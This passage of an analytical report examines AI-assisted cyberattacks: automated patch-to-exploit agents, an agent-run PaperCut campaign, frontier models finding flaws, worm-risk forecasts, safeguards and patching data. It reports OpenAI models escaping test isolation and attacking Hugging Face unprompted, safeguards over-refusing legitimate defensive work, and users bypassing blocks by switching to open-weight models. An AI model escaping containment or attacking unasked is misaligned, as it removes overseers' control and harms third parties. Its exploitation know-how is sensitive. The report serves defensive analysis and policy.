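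An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose there are 10 skilled and 10 unskilled operators, and five of the unskilled but only one of the skilled leave their systems open. Researchers would find those six and conclude that 83% of attackers who use agents are unskilled, when the true share is half.

The bias probably favours both claims. Unskilled people are easier to find, which favours the claim about people, and they tend to use simple flaws, which favours the claim about method. A careful group that used agents to find a new flaw in a widely used product would not appear in the open folders or the Cairn pages, and might come to light only when a victim noticed.

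This problem affects the Korean case less than the others, because the breaches were known before CrowdStrike published the attacker's files. Without the open folders, people would still have known about the theft, but probably much less about who did it or how much AI helped. The Zhuhai case weakens the link between carelessness and lack of skill, since the operator was competent and the agent made the mistake. If agents regularly expose competent operators too, the known cases are a fairer sample than the invented example suggests, at least until those operators learn to keep agents out of their home folders.

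## AI and new vulnerabilities

The campaigns against shops, banks and office software relied on published flaws or elementary mistakes, which is consistent with the method claim. The evidence against it comes from work that used to need an expert, such as writing the first exploit for a flaw or finding a previously unknown one. Some of this work starts from flaws the software's maker has just fixed, and some involves software that experts have examined for years.

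### From a patch to an exploit

An attacker with the old and new versions of a program can compare them, see which lines changed, work out what the old lines allowed, and write an exploit for unpatched machines. Security researchers have done this by hand for decades. It takes skill and often days of work, which gives owners some time to install the patch.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes a system that automates the whole process of exploiting newly patched flaws. Google's researchers found it on an exposed server and named it exploit_agent. Otto (2026) explains in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that when a patch for widely used software appears, several AI agents compare the software before and after the patch, infer what was wrong, write an exploit and launch it.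 Some of the models are commercial and others run on the attackers' own machines.

The server also held stolen data that pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. Comments in the code were in Russian, but Google didn't name a group. Its analysts believe this is the first time attackers have automated everything from discovering a flaw to exploiting it. That overstates the discovery step, because the software's maker had already found the flaw and the agents only had to understand the fix.

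It is also unclear how well the system works. Matthews (2026) notes in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that Google didn't disclose how many organisations the attackers had broken into, and that some AI-written exploits fail. After the makers of PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work, and Otto reports that AI had probably written them. But one working exploit is enough, since other attackers can copy it.

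A controlled experiment gives better evidence of what an attacker could do. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes tests by the research group Epoch AI on the Firefox browser. Mozilla publishes fixes in Firefox's source code before it ships them to users, and attackers can use this "patch gap". The researchers gave GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, only the information available when each version came out. They asked it to build a web page that would steal a file from any visitor's computer.

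GLM 5.3 broke into all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, without a further click from the visitor. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including building a realistic test environment. That is about $17,000 per version, which is a better estimate of what a first attempt costs. An attacker who kept going would get closer to $1,000 per version. The researchers also spent around $100,000 on Google's Chrome but never broke in.

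A Firefox user who installed every update on the day it arrived would still have been vulnerable, so the flaws don't count as known weaknesses even though the fix was public. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which patched it on 27 October. An open-weight model had therefore built an attack that combined a recently fixed flaw with a true zero-day, and no provider's safeguards had stopped it.

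### The PaperCut campaign

An attacker had similar help in a campaign against PaperCut, a program that schools and companies use to manage printing. GreyNoise, which runs sensors to watch attacks on the internet, traced the campaign to an attacker who probably speaks Russian.

PaperCut's maker published its advisory about the two flaws on 27 August 2026, four days before this attacker set up a workspace. The attacker first downloaded that advisory, along with the patched and unpatched versions of the program. The two flaws were therefore n-days, and every victim could have installed the fix.

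The attacker used Codex, connected to a DeepSeek model. The agents compared the two versions, wrote an exploit and tested it on a practice network. The attacker broke into the first real target, in Australia, just under four hours after starting, and had full control of that organisation's network a little over two hours later. The main attack began the next morning, and hundreds of agents got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 within the first hour.

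By 2 September the attacker had broken into at least 440 PaperCut systems at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries, as well as some systems whose owners GreyNoise couldn't identify. Almost half of the systems were in education. Later stages of the attack worked much less often:

| Stage reached | Systems | Share of 440 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker could run commands | 440 | 100% |
| Agents collected passwords | 280 | 64% |
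| Agents collected deeper system or network secrets | 147 | 33% |
| Attacker controlled the whole network | 12 | 3% |

The 3% partly reflects delays by the attacker, who left many of the systems alone for days after getting in. Ordinary protection also helped. In at least one case, a Cloudflare web firewall stopped the attack.

Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes files that the attacker left in an open folder. In some of them, an AI assistant recorded what it had done for its user, what was blocking it and what to try next, so that a later session could continue. An early full run had 517 targets. One file from the same day sorts 291 failures by cause. In 161 of them, the attack triggered the flaw but the expected output never appeared, and in 60 it ran but could not create an administrator account. The attacker's programs then grouped targets by problem and retried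 them for up to 100 rounds.

If the 291 failures were among the 517 targets, attacks on the other 226 succeeded, or about 44%. That is several times the success rate of the largest Cairn operation, but the PaperCut attacker had filtered out systems that weren't running PaperCut, while the Cairn agents had to look for a weakness at each shop.

Blackpoint Cyber concludes that AI mattered most because it reduced the human effort of building, fixing and repeating the attack, and that the techniques were familiar. The attacker was not a beginner either, since the same internet address had been used in attacks on products from five other makers since early July, and the attacker already had a list of countries to avoid. (The agents didn't fully follow the list. GreyNoise counted 20 of the 440 systems in the 28 excluded countries, though the attacker also changed the list along the way.) The PaperCut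 attack therefore fits the method claim but doesn't support the people claim.

AI weakens one of the reasons for expecting most flaws to stay harmless. Few vulnerabilities get a public exploit in their first year, and attackers use the ones with public exploits far more often than the rest. The PaperCut attacker searched for public exploits but didn't have to wait for someone to write one. If any competent attacker can produce an exploit in an afternoon, many flaws that used to be too much trouble to exploit become usable, and owners who take a week to install patches are no longer safe.

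### New flaws that are easy to find

A flaw can be new without being difficult to find, as with the missing login checks that the Cairn agents found. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how two free AI models helped Greg Otto, the editor of the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, who had never written code, find, test and report a flaw in six hours.

One of the models, Google's Gemini Flash 3.8, helped him choose a target. He wanted software that people used and trusted but that researchers hadn't examined as heavily as an operating system. He chose WPIDE, a plugin that lets WordPress site owners edit files and run code on their servers. More than 40,000 sites use it. The models told him what to install and which piece of code to search for, and explained terms he didn't know.

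He found a flaw that would let an attacker trick a logged-in administrator's browser into making changes to the site. Developers have known about this kind of mistake for decades, and WordPress provides a standard check that prevents it. A security company confirmed the flaw within 24 hours, and it was listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. CyberScoop describes it as critical, though Otto doubted that it would lead to a major wave of attacks. An attacker would have to lure an administrator to a prepared web page.

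The plugin's flaw was a zero-day by any definition, while the flaws behind the Firefox attacks were partly public and much harder to use. Novelty and difficulty are separate:

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Known flaw** | Weak passwords on exposed firewalls | Firefox exploit built from a published fix |
| **New flaw** | Missing check in the WordPress plugin | The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD |

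Otto had some advantages over the average script kiddie because he knew the industry and could judge the models' advice about what would matter, but few criminals know less about code than he did. The experiment supports the people claim more than it counts against the method claim, because he found an old kind of mistake in a place where nobody had looked.

Carlini and colleagues predicted that models would find easy flaws in products with few users. They explained that nobody had looked for these flaws because, although such software is less well protected and cheaper to attack, the expected return has been too low to justify the cost. A model that makes the search cheaper could make these attacks worthwhile.

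As an invented example, suppose an attacker could reach 1% of the plugin's 40,000 sites and make $20 from each. The flaw would be worth $8,000. That might not be enough for a specialist who had to search several plugins for weeks, but it is a very good return on six hours with free software. If only 400 sites used the plugin, the flaw would be worth $80, and only a fully automatic search would pay.

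Criminals have tried to use a zero-day that AI helped them exploit. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the attempt in May 2026, and SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) calls it the first confirmed case. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular free program for managing computers over the web. The criminals planned to use it on a large scale, but mistakes in setting it up probably spoiled the attack. Google told the program's maker, which released a patch. The case counts against the method claim more clearly than PaperCut does, because no fix existed when the exploit was built, though it did little known damage.

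### Mythos and flaws in major software

Widely used software is the best test of new capability because experts have already found most of its simple mistakes. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. On his blog, the researcher and programmer Simon Willison quoted one of the company's examples, in which the model combined four flaws into a single attack on a browser.

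Anthropic gave access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing instead of releasing it to the public. The programme was for organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use and set a price of $25 per million units of text input and $125 per million units of text output.

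Outside testers have confirmed much of what Anthropic reported about the model's skill. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that it solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete the institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

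Like RAND's exercises, the practice network had no defenders, so AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it a way in. These exercises test whether a model can carry out an attack, not whether it can find a new flaw in software like Firefox.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats building exploits as a separate skill. It combines about fifteen benchmarks of that skill into one index and compares Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5). Some people had thought the two models were equal because early comparisons used an older version of Mythos, or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

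The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 organisations that used the model under Glasswing, the number of recorded high and critical flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But these organisations had also received a great deal of free computing, and earlier models might have found the same flaws with the same budget. The security start-up AISLE claimed that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised.

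Mozilla and the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had very different experiences with Mythos Preview. Mozilla thought it was as good as an elite researcher, although it didn't find any new kind of flaw. The curl maintainers had already used several AI tools on their code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and reported four false ones, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Perhaps those tools had found most of what any of these models could find. That would be good news for well-maintained software, but few projects get as much attention as curl.

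The difference between finding flaws and writing exploits matters for misuse because both attackers and defenders need to find flaws, but only attackers need exploits that work on real targets. Defenders get some benefit from working exploits, which prove that reported flaws are real and save staff from checking false alarms. Epoch AI thinks this is one of Mythos Preview's main practical advantages. Still, the model's clearest advance is in writing exploits, a skill attackers lacked more than the ability to find flaws.

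Other models have since come closer. Anthropic's Mythos 5, released in June, was modestly better than the preview. On a test of completing an attack from beginning to end, made by the company Irregular, it succeeded 36.7% of the time, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. In July, Kues (2026), in *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE*, reported that he had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find such a flaw, which let an outsider run code on WordPress sites, for $25. His employer, the security company Searchlight Cyber, delayed publishing details to give site owners a weekend to update.

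The gap between $25 and $500,000 exaggerates how much cheaper such flaws have become. Kues is a security researcher who knew what to ask for, and the $25 leaves out his time and training. The brokers' price also reflects how rare a working exploit is and how much buyers want one. If many people can find a flaw like this for $25, exploit prices should fall, and more criminals could afford them.

GLM 5.3, the open-weight model that broke into Firefox, came out in August, four months after the Mythos announcement. It isn't known to be as good as Mythos Preview, and it failed on Chrome. But it could do some of the work that Anthropic had thought too dangerous to offer the public in April, so restricting one company's model seems to give defenders months rather than years.

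### Why a few attacks could outweigh thousands

A few new exploits could add more damage than thousands of ordinary break-ins, as in the invented example of skilled groups and unskilled attackers. How likely that is depends on how unevenly losses are spread.

Many kinds of loss roughly follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of total losses caused by the largest fraction p of events is

share = p^(1 − 1/α)

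Here α is greater than 1, and a lower α means that rare events are more extreme. The largest 1% of attacks cause 10% of the losses if α is 2, and 46% if α is 1.2. Nobody knows α very precisely for cyberattacks, because the estimate depends on a handful of very large events. But if it is close to 1, a few events cause most of the damage.

The largest cyberattacks so far were probably two computer worms in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion. By that estimate, NotPetya did as much damage as nearly 17,000 thefts the size of the one from DraftKings customers. Both worms scrambled or destroyed data, and both could have done more damage. An accidental off switch stopped WannaCry after seven hours, and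 NotPetya's makers aimed it mainly at Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think worst-case versions could have cost around $100 billion.

The WannaCry and NotPetya worms both depended on exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. A group called the Shadow Brokers leaked the exploits in April 2017, and attackers had used them in both worms within two months. Halstead and Righetti treat this as a natural experiment, because other people already had the motive and the ability to write the rest of a worm, and the leak supplied the exploit they lacked. They call an exploit "elite" if it spreads without anyone clicking, gives the attacker a high level of control and works on widely used software.

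### Estimates of the risk from AI-made worms

To estimate that risk, GovAI and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). The survey ran from July 2025 to January 2026, before Mythos Preview, with 17 to 21 respondents in each round.

Respondents compared two situations. In the first, AI stopped improving. In the second, a study at the end of 2025 had found that access to the best models enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit alone in three months of full-time work. The survey assumed by default that companies would release the models with open weights and no safeguards. Halstead and Righetti estimated the risk both by multiplying separate estimates of attackers' ability, their willingness and the potential damage, and by asking respondents directly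 about the overall risk.

| Estimate | Change if AI makes elite exploits much easier |
|---|---|
| Expected yearly damage from the first major worm, from the multiplied estimates | Up by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion |
| Median chance of a worm causing $10 billion or more in 2026 | Roughly three times as high |
| Median expected damage from all such worms in 2026 | Two to five times as high, reaching tens of billions of dollars |

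Tripling the risk of a rare attack can add a lot of expected damage even if most years pass without one. Suppose the chance of a $10 billion worm in any year rose from 5% to 15% (the percentages are invented). Expected damage would rise by $1 billion a year, but about 85 years in 100 would still pass without such a worm. A year without one is therefore weak evidence that the risk hasn't grown, and studies of forum posts or banned accounts could easily miss the increase.

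The estimates are much less certain than those of most risk studies. Respondents had read an early version of GovAI's report before answering, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm it. They also disagreed widely about how willing states would be to launch a worm and how capable mid-level attackers already were. The researchers suggest treating the results only as order-of-magnitude estimates.

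The figures are also conditional on AI reaching a certain level. Halstead and Righetti didn't think it had done so when they wrote, because no company had released a model like Mythos without strong safeguards. The median forecast for reaching that level was 2031 among the surveyed experts and 2029 among superforecasters. After Mythos, GovAI described both dates as conservative and found it hard to rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos would qualify.

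Even so, the worm argument doesn't fit neatly with the two claims. Worms are old, and Microsoft had patched the main flaw behind WannaCry two months before the attack. A copy of WannaCry made with AI would support the method claim, narrowly read, because this kind of attack was already possible. It would also support the people claim if its author couldn't have built the exploit before. But it would contradict the broader idea that AI mostly automates easy attacks, since the exploit was the difficult part. The worst outcome might come from people using an old method that they previously lacked the ability to use.

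### Were exploits what limited criminals?

The usual reply is that criminals have seldom needed new exploits. Bulk attackers have relied on a tiny share of known flaws, and the firewall attacker got into hundreds of networks using only passwords. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat group, made the same point when he presented the exploit_agent findings. Matthews quotes him as saying that attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale."

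Counts of zero-days partly support the view that AI mostly automates easy attacks. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google tracked 100 zero-days used in attacks in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. AI models improved greatly over those years, but attackers didn't use noticeably more zero-days.

That may have changed in 2026. Otto reports that Google counted about 11 zero-days a month earlier in the year and 22 in August, nearly three times the 2025 average of eight a month. If zero-days occurred independently at a steady rate of 11 a month, only about 0.2% of months would have 22 or more. But attackers often use several flaws together, so a few campaigns could explain a high count. Google's count also doesn't show how many of the flaws AI found or how much damage the attacks did.

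A new exploit adds much less to ordinary crime than to a worm. A thief who wants card data can choose among thousands of neglected sites, but a worm has to spread through well-maintained networks too. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands or even millions of machines. According to Halstead and Righetti, better security has since made this much harder, and states have carried out the recent major attacks.

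A criminal interested only in money has little reason to release a worm that destroys data, because Herley's condition for a profitable attack depends on what the attacker earns, not on what the victims lose. WannaCry's makers collected well under $1 million in ransom, a tiny fraction of the damage. The risk of such a worm comes mostly from states and from people who hold a grudge or want to cause chaos, but also from criminals who lose control of a worm they meant to keep small.

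### Defenders with the same models

The other reply is that defenders can use AI to find the flaws first. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that about 50 partners, including Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare, found more than 10,000 high and critical flaws in the programme's first month. That is over a hundred times the number of zero-days Google saw attackers use in all of 2025. Attackers would never have exploited most of the 10,000, so the figure is a poor guide to how many attacks the fixes will prevent.

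Fixing most of a program's flaws may not make it safe, because an attacker needs only one. Suppose a program has 100 flaws that a model could find, and an attacker has an independent 5% chance of finding each. The attacker then has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one. If defenders first remove 90 of the flaws, the attacker still has a 40% chance of finding one of the remaining ten.

The example assumes that both sides search independently. If they use the same model, they should tend to find the same flaws, and a defender who searches first removes the ones an attacker is most likely to find. This is the best argument for giving defenders early access. Respondents in GovAI's survey estimated that a four-month head start would reduce the risk from worms, though several doubted that four months would be enough.

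Defenders also have to get fixes onto machines. PaperCut's maker had fixed the flaws before the campaign started, but hundreds of organisations hadn't installed the update. A system like exploit_agent could also use each published fix to help build an exploit. In another invented example, owners update half of the remaining vulnerable machines every 14 days. If attackers need 30 days to build an exploit, 23% of the machines are still open by then. If AI cuts that to one day, 95% are. Finding more flaws could then help attackers in the short run, unless owners install patches faster too.

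Firefox and Chrome have responded by moving to weekly updates. Ament and colleagues think a week may still be too long, since GLM 5.3 needed less than two days. They suggest keeping security fixes out of public code until the update is ready. That helps less with programs whose source code is private, because attackers can compare the finished versions. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can do this with Windows.

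The owner of a WordPress site depends on a plugin's author, who may be one person working in their spare time, to respond to reports of flaws. AI has made these reports much easier to produce, including bad ones, and volunteer maintainers complain of being swamped by them. An attacker who finds a flaw in the plugin can exploit it before the author responds.

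## What checked earlier tools, and what carries over to AI

People other than software authors and site owners, such as the companies that sold domain names to booters, could act against some earlier attack tools. The table compares who could act in each case and how much difference their actions made.

| Tool | Who gained ability | Where others could apply pressure | Remedy | Measured effect | Nearest AI equivalent |
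|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SATAN | People who couldn't check a network by hand | Owners of the machines | Fixing the faults it listed | Weak: 20 months later, up to 65% of prominent sites still had known weaknesses | An assistant that writes scanners |
| Metasploit | People who couldn't adapt an exploit | Software makers and owners | Automatic updates, coordinated disclosure | No clean measurement | Agents that turn published fixes into exploits |
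| Booters | Customers with almost no skill | Websites, adverts, domain sellers, payment firms | Seizures, warnings, search adverts | Falls of up to about 40%, lasting weeks or a few months | Sellers of unrestricted chatbots |
| Password-testing programs | Buyers of stolen lists and configuration files | The login page | A second login step | Texted codes stopped every automated attack in Google's 2019 study | Login bots written by a coding assistant |
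| Scrapers | Anyone who wants data in bulk | The website and its regulators | Rate limits, fines | No clean measurement; rented addresses defeat simple limits | Agents that can read a page after its layout changes |

The clearest successes came from changes at the target that made the attack fail. Action against suppliers lost its effect as new sellers replaced the old ones, and prosecutors seldom used the laws against attack tools.

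Metasploit's developers couldn't see whom a user attacked. Booter operators saw every order but profited from the attacks. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers also sees each request, and most of its customers aren't criminals, so it has both the means and a reason to act against misuse.

### Refusals, monitoring and bans

OpenAI trains its models to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as one to steal passwords. An attacker can leave out the incriminating part, so separate programs called classifiers also watch for suspicious activity. Guru and colleagues report that classifiers on Anthropic's most capable models block work such as developing ransomware or copying out data in bulk as soon as someone asks for it.

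A user blocked by one model may still get help from another. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, to the general public. Its safeguards send some questions about hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The cybersecurity news site teiss quotes Anthropic's Dianne Penn on the example of a student who asks for help finding vulnerabilities in a piece of code. In that case, she says, Fable 5 refuses and Opus 4.8 answers.

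Single requests often look harmless, which is why the 2025 espionage group split its attacks into small jobs. Providers therefore also examine what an account does over time. Guru and colleagues found that credential stuffing and targeted phishing were about as common among the highest-risk accounts as among the lowest, so requests for them are poor warning signs. Accounts that used AI to move between machines in a breached network had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts, though some of that gap exists because the scoring method gives such techniques extra weight. Anthropic has adjusted its classifiers to look for these techniques and is developing ways to spot agents that carry out many steps without human involvement.

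A ban comes after the model has already helped, and the user can try to open another account.

### When the block stops a defender

A model can't verify whether a user has permission to scan a site or test its logins, so blocking scanners and scrapers also blocks hired testers, researchers and site owners.

Anthropic's rules allow people to test systems they own. *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code to look for simple weaknesses in his own project. Claude Code found one that he could fix by changing a single line, and then the safeguards stopped it from continuing. He finished the work with GLM 5.3, the open-weight model that Epoch AI had used against Firefox. This is one person's experience, though his post drew more than 500 votes on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers.

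Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, ran into the same problem during a real break-in. To reconstruct what the intruder had done, its staff had to give a model many attack commands and pieces of malicious code. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), commercial models' safeguards blocked these requests, so the staff switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

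The intruders were OpenAI's own models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company was testing their hacking skills with reduced safeguards when they got past the controls meant to isolate them. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". His business depends on open models, but blocking by content does cause the delay he describes.

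Providers have responded by asking defenders to identify themselves. OpenAI added tiers to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in April 2026, after some partners complained that its models refused legitimate questions. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that the highest tier gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions on work such as vulnerability research. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI also made its classifiers block vetted defenders less often, while still restricting requests that could enable real harm.

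Anthropic's public models "block most cyber work", in the words of Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The company's help page is more generous. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists what anyone may still do, including reviewing code for security, patching known problems and finding vulnerabilities in their own source code. Analysing malware or checking that an exploit works may trigger a block, and people who need to do this can apply for one of three levels of access:

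- Defense Access is the only level open to individuals, such as independent researchers and volunteer maintainers.
- Red Team Access is for organisations only. (A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission, to test it.)
- Specialized Access is also for organisations, and Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government.

Members normally have to let Anthropic keep records of their use so that it can look for misuse. It may turn away organisations that it can't verify, or that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. It aims to answer applications within seven business days, which is too slow to help a company that discovers a break-in today and hasn't already joined.

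### Whether the friction reduces crime

Several findings suggest that safeguards hinder criminals. Half of RAND's volunteers with AI met refusals, and forum members complained that workarounds rarely lasted more than a week. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic paid outside testers to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would defeat its safeguards in general. They found none in over 1,000 hours, Insurance Journal reports. Johnson of CyberScoop describes a test in which safeguards cut a model's success rate to 1%.

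None of this measures crime. Testers who fail to find a universal method may still find narrower ones, and a criminal needs only one that works for the task. TechInformed reports that, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the number of companies with published safety frameworks doubled in a year, but "real-world evidence of their effectiveness remains limited."

Attackers can also switch models. All four of the best-documented agent campaigns of 2026 (the Zhuhai operator, the largest Cairn operation, the South Korean banks and PaperCut) used a DeepSeek model for at least some of the work. The operators may have chosen DeepSeek for reasons other than refusals by other models, so this is weaker evidence of substitution than it first appears. DeepSeek's models are cheap, and at least three of the operators seem to have been Chinese speakers. If they used DeepSeek's online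 service instead of running their own copy, the company could have seen their requests and closed their accounts, though it may monitor misuse less strictly than other providers.

Open-weight models have improved enough to be a serious alternative. Semgrep, which sells code-checking software, reports in *We have Mythos at Home* that GLM-5.2 beat a leading coding agent on Semgrep's own security test. SRLabs, a security consultancy, ran a much smaller model on a Mac laptop and found about as many weaknesses in two apps as leading models did, though only after writing supporting software to guide it. These tests measured how well models find flaws, which is only part of an attack. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that GLM-5.2's release in June 2026 removed most of the remaining obstacles for attackers, because they could now run a capable agent privately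 and train it not to refuse.

Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, said in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT than open models, because open models take considerable expertise and computing power. This can be true even if Saxe is right about what a capable attacker is able to do, since Walton is describing what most attackers bother to do.

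How much a block achieves depends on how many people switch and how good their substitute is. If a share *s* of blocked users move to another model, and that model gives them a fraction *r* of the help they would have had, then

share of AI's added harm prevented = 1 − s × r

This assumes that people who give up go back to what they could do without AI. The figures below are invented.

| Blocked users | Share who switch | Help from the substitute | Added harm prevented |
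|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled criminals, open models hard to run | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Unskilled criminals, open models easy to run | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| A skilled group | 90% | 80% | 28% |

Friction should therefore work best against large numbers of unskilled users, the group the people claim is about, and worst against skilled groups. It also weakens as open models become easier to run. That may happen before home computers can run the best ones, because users can pay others to do the difficult part. Meredith Burkart of the security company Halcyon told Axios that underground markets already sell modified versions of mainstream models and AI hacking tools. Like booters, these sellers have to advertise, so police can find them.

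### How breaches begin

An attack that uses AI still has to get into somebody's system, whether or not the model has safeguards. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Software flaws were the most common way in, for the first time in the report's 19 years.

| How attackers first got in | 2025 report | 2026 report |
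|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a vulnerability | 20% | 31% |
| Phishing | 16% | 16% |
| Stolen or misused passwords | 22% | 13% |
| Pretexting (talking someone into helping, often by phone) | Not listed | 6% |

The share of breaches that began with passwords fell partly because Verizon started counting pretexting separately. Without that change, it would have been 16%. Passwords still matter after the first step, since attackers used stolen or misused ones at some point in 39% of breaches. The rise in exploited flaws may also be partly due to the sample, because Verizon gathered more data than before on large extortion campaigns, in which one flaw can let attackers into hundreds of companies.

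AI is unlikely to be the main cause of the rise, because the data end before AI-assisted vulnerability research took off in 2026, as Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out. The phishing figures are more informative about AI. Phishing made up 44% of the ways of getting in that Anthropic's banned users asked about, yet phishing's share of breaches hardly changed. Verizon infers that AI may not have made phishing more successful against organisations, though it could have helped fraud against individuals, which the report doesn't cover.

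### How long known flaws stay open

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Verizon checked how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with them. In 2025 the organisations fully fixed 26% of the listed flaws they had, down from 38% a year earlier. They left 16% alone and fixed the other 58% on only some of their machines. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. By comparison, a 2021 CISA order gave US federal agencies two weeks to fix most newly listed flaws, and Cyber Essentials, a British government-backed certificate in basic security, requires serious ones to be fixed within 14 days.

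Owners closed 63.7 million openings before CISA had listed the flaw concerned, 30% more than in 2024, but these made up a smaller share of the total (12%, down from 17%) because there was more to fix. Verizon also found that 60 to 70% of openings remained a week after a scan first detected them, whatever the year and however well run the organisation. After 28 days, 35% remained.

By these figures, an attacker who can build an exploit in one week instead of four reaches nearly twice as many openings. Barchart, a financial news site that carried the announcement of the report, says AI is shrinking the time attackers need from months to hours. Even the best-run organisations can't patch everything fast enough to keep up.

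Defenders can choose better which flaws to patch first. Verizon's researchers followed about 1,000 listed flaws for six years and found that attackers tend to return to the ones they have used recently. The chance of a new attack within 30 days halves once a flaw has gone unused for a month, halves again at three months and again at about nine. A flaw's age is a poor guide, since 80% of the flaws under near-constant attack dated from before 2024. The researchers warn that attackers may follow this pattern because exploits take effort to build and keep in use, and AI could reduce that effort. An attacker with cheap AI agents might go back to flaws that others had abandoned.

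### Logins, defaults and exposed machines

Organisations are also slow to fix insecure settings. Among the suppliers whose cloud accounts Verizon could examine, only 23% had fixed every case of missing or faulty multi-factor authentication. Half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions remained after almost eight months.

Secure defaults help because nobody has to remember to turn them on. In Verizon's figures, 37% of organisations had an administrator account without a second login step on a general cloud service, but only 14% had one on Snowflake, a data storage company whose customers suffered a wave of thefts in 2024. Verizon thinks the customers learned from the thefts. Snowflake also made a second step the default for people in new accounts that October, so the figures can't show how much of the difference came from the thefts and how much from the new default.

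An owner can also take a machine off the public internet. Between June and October 2025, Verizon's scans found 45,000 to 50,000 outdated wireless modems with their management pages open to anyone. Attackers use such devices to disguise where their traffic comes from. Many of the modems are at remote sites and hard to replace, so Verizon suggests at least separating them from the rest of the network.

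### What to do if easy attacks dominate

If AI mostly adds more of the old attacks, extra security spending should go on fixing publicly known flaws, requiring a second login step and closing exposed services. The firewall attacker AWS described would have failed against owners who had taken the last two steps.

Providers should then watch for volume. An account that runs agents against 1,200 unrelated shops looks very different from a company testing its own site, even if each request is ambiguous. Police should concentrate on the sellers of stolen passwords, unrestricted chatbots and rented connections, and expect to repeat the work, as they have with booters.

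Withholding the strongest models matters much less in this case, because a cheaper model can find a missing login check. Broad blocks on security questions also become hard to justify, because they slow defenders down and stop few attackers, who could do the same job with an ordinary scanner.

### What to do if new capability dominates

If the worst harm comes from new exploits for widely used software, the case for restricting release is much stronger. The US government tried restricting release in June 2026. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline within days of launching them, to comply with an order that barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later, the government let a small group of defenders use Mythos 5. The same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to approved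 customers at the government's request, but said this process shouldn't become the long-term default.

An executive order that month also set up voluntary government checks of up to 30 days before a model's release. Organisations typically take 43 days to fix a listed flaw, so even if a model found every important flaw on the first day and every maker had a patch ready that day, many machines would still be vulnerable at release.

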